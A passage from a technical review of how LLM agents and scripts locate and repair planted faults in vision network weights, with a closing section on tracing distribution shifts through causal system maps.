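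Locating a fault was not enough to repair it. Li and colleagues gave the reference to three scripts designed to return the activations to normal. None repaired any of the 12 networks, and one lowered the accuracy of all three fault-free networks by 1.1 to 1.8 points. The scripts matched statistics but did not identify what had changed. When two blocks have been swapped, the repair is to swap them back, and adjusting their activations is at best a rough substitute.

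A network's own weights can sometimes serve as the reference. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, the gradient for the offset of class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class and pₖ otherwise, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the offsets. If the offsets started near zero, a large sum means that something altered them after training. Two agents used this check on the object detector, where the offsets added up to 6.03 and the planted error was 6. The check works only in the final layer, and not with optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately.

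The biggest open question is how a reference performs when a fault and a natural shift occur together. On snowy photographs, even a fault-free ResNet would deviate from its stored statistics in the early layers. ImageNet-v2 is so close to ImageNet that Li and colleagues could treat most deviations as signs of a fault. They did not test a faulty network on strongly shifted images, where deviations caused by the shift could hide those caused by the fault.

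### Faults that hide each other or erase the evidence

The drift that one fault causes in later layers can mask a second fault. Suppose an engineer repairs layer 3 in the five-layer example and the deviations become 0.08, 0.06, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.30. Layer 5 now stands out. Before the repair, its deviation of 1.15 could have come entirely from layer 3, so applying the rule once can't show whether layer 5 has its own fault.

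The agents often stopped after the first repair, and put the remaining loss down to noise or to the data. None of nine runs on ViT-B/16 found the flipped first-layer filters in a network that also had permuted channels. Those filters come first, so the reference might have been expected to reveal them. One likely reason it didn't is that flipping hardly changes the variance of a first layer's output. For a filter with weights a and b on two neighbouring pixels that both have variance s and covariance t, the output variance is

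a²s + b²s + 2abt,

and swapping a and b leaves this unchanged. Photographs are not perfectly regular, but the cancellation should be close. Even as the only fault, flipped first-layer filters were hard to find, and two of the three agents needed 24 and 36 runs of the network to repair them.

The scoring can also hide a second fault. In classifiers that received negative images and had some weights stored in the wrong axis order, undoing the negative alone gave a recovery of 0.92 to 0.97. That counts as a repair, although those weights are still in the wrong order.

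Re-estimating batch normalisation statistics, a common remedy for shift, can erase the evidence of where a fault lies. Li and colleagues flipped the filters in six layers of a segmentation network and then re-estimated all its statistics on deployment images. Every deviation between stored and measured values was then close to zero, even though the filters were still wrong. They expected at most one of three repair attempts by agents to succeed, but all three did. The agents noticed that the large and small weights were in reversed positions compared with other parts of the network. Each repair used 47 or 48 of the 50 permitted runs. An engineer who tries re-estimation first should keep the old statistics, because they may be needed to find the cause.

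### Scripts and unfamiliar faults

The first-layer rule and many of the repairs don't need a language model. Before the agents ran, Li and colleagues prepared repair scripts that covered two of the seven faults in the first classification round. The agents did no better than the scripts on those two faults. On the other five, the best combination of scripts restored little, except for wrong axis order in ResNet-50.

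After the main rounds, they wrote a better script using what they had learned from the faults and the agents' solutions. The script measures each layer's deviation, picks suspect layers and tries a list of possible repairs. It keeps a repair only if the score rises by at least a point on each of two separate sets of labelled images. They tested the script on segmentation and detection models but not on classifiers. It repaired 30 of 48 damaged models, compared with 33 for the agents, and did not edit any undamaged models.

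Li and colleagues then planted five new kinds of fault in the segmentation network, such as a reversed sign or filters shifted by one position. The agents repaired all 15 models, while the unchanged script repaired four. The comparison is tilted towards the agents because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were not on the script's list. With five more entries, the script could have repaired them too. The result shows that it is useful not to have to know the kinds of fault in advance, but it doesn't measure how often unfamiliar faults occur in real systems.

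Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, reports that a fixed automatic procedure chose the right type of repair in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion parameters and the same tools. That model was different from the one behind the agents in the planted-fault study, so this doesn't contradict their results. *WeightBench* (2026) concludes that language models still lack the precision to repair weights without serious side effects. The agents in the planted-fault study, however, lowered no model's score by more than 0.03 points, perhaps because they could test an edit on labelled images before submitting it.

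### Traces of the experiment itself

All the planted faults had to have a known repair that worked well, and most were tidy changes, such as a reversal, a swap or a shift by one. Success on them is weak evidence of success on scattered damage, or on a network that never learned the features it needs for street photographs. The agents could not compute gradients, and Li and colleagues did not test gradient rankings either, so it is unknown whether filter saliency or relative gradient norm would have found the altered layers.

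A planted fault can also leave clues that a natural one would not. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) describes an agent that located damaged weights by their extra digits. The original weights were stored with few digits, but the calculation that damaged them used more. Once the extra digits were rounded away, the agent repaired neither of the two models unaided. Tests that add noise or rescale weights can leave the same trace, but flips and exchanges do not, since they only move existing numbers.

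The agents may also have recognised a familiar network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 reads small networks partly through correct arithmetic and partly from memorised facts about public datasets. To check for this, Li and colleagues retrained the segmentation network and rearranged its internal channels without changing its outputs. The agents still repaired eight of nine damaged copies, so they weren't just recalling the published weights. But retraining changed the convolution weights by only about 4%, so general knowledge of such networks could still have helped.

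Language models also judged the diagnoses. The first judge was the AI coding assistant that ran the experiments. It had the correct answers but judged each round before seeing that round's scores. The second was Claude Opus 5.5 again, in a fresh session, and it agreed on 154 of 156 diagnoses. This agreement shows that the two models applied the criteria consistently, but they could share errors. The 123 repairs don't depend on either judge, because Li and colleagues measured them on separate test images. A simple program could have checked the location in each diagnosis by comparing the layer the agent named with the one the experimenters had altered.

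### Tracing a shift to its source outside the network

If the images are already different when they reach the network, comparing layers can't explain why. A camera may have changed, a program may be resizing pictures incorrectly, or the scenes being photographed may look different. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing such causes with a diagram of the whole system, with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it helps determine.

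For a quantity X with direct causes C, the method compares the conditional distribution P(X | C) in two periods, such as this week and last week. If X has changed but P(X | C) has not, the shift came from X's causes. If P(X | C) has changed, the step that produces X has itself changed. This is similar to testing whether a layer adds drift or only passes it on.

Leest and colleagues use the example of a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and ranks special offers for them. When the rankings shift, the first view of the map shows which part of the system is responsible, perhaps the customer activity data. A second view shows the steps inside that part, where the cause might be a program that misreads activity logs. If no internal step explains the change, a third view adds outside causes, such as poor service that made customers less active. Some shifts remain unexplained,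 because the map may lack the relevant cause.

For an image classifier, a similar map could run from the scene through the camera, file decoding, resizing and colour conversion to the network. A change in P(converted image | decoded image) would point to the colour conversion before anyone examined conv1. The proposal is untested, and Leest and colleagues list simulations and trials in working systems as future research. The proposal would also require detailed records from every step, which many companies don't keep.
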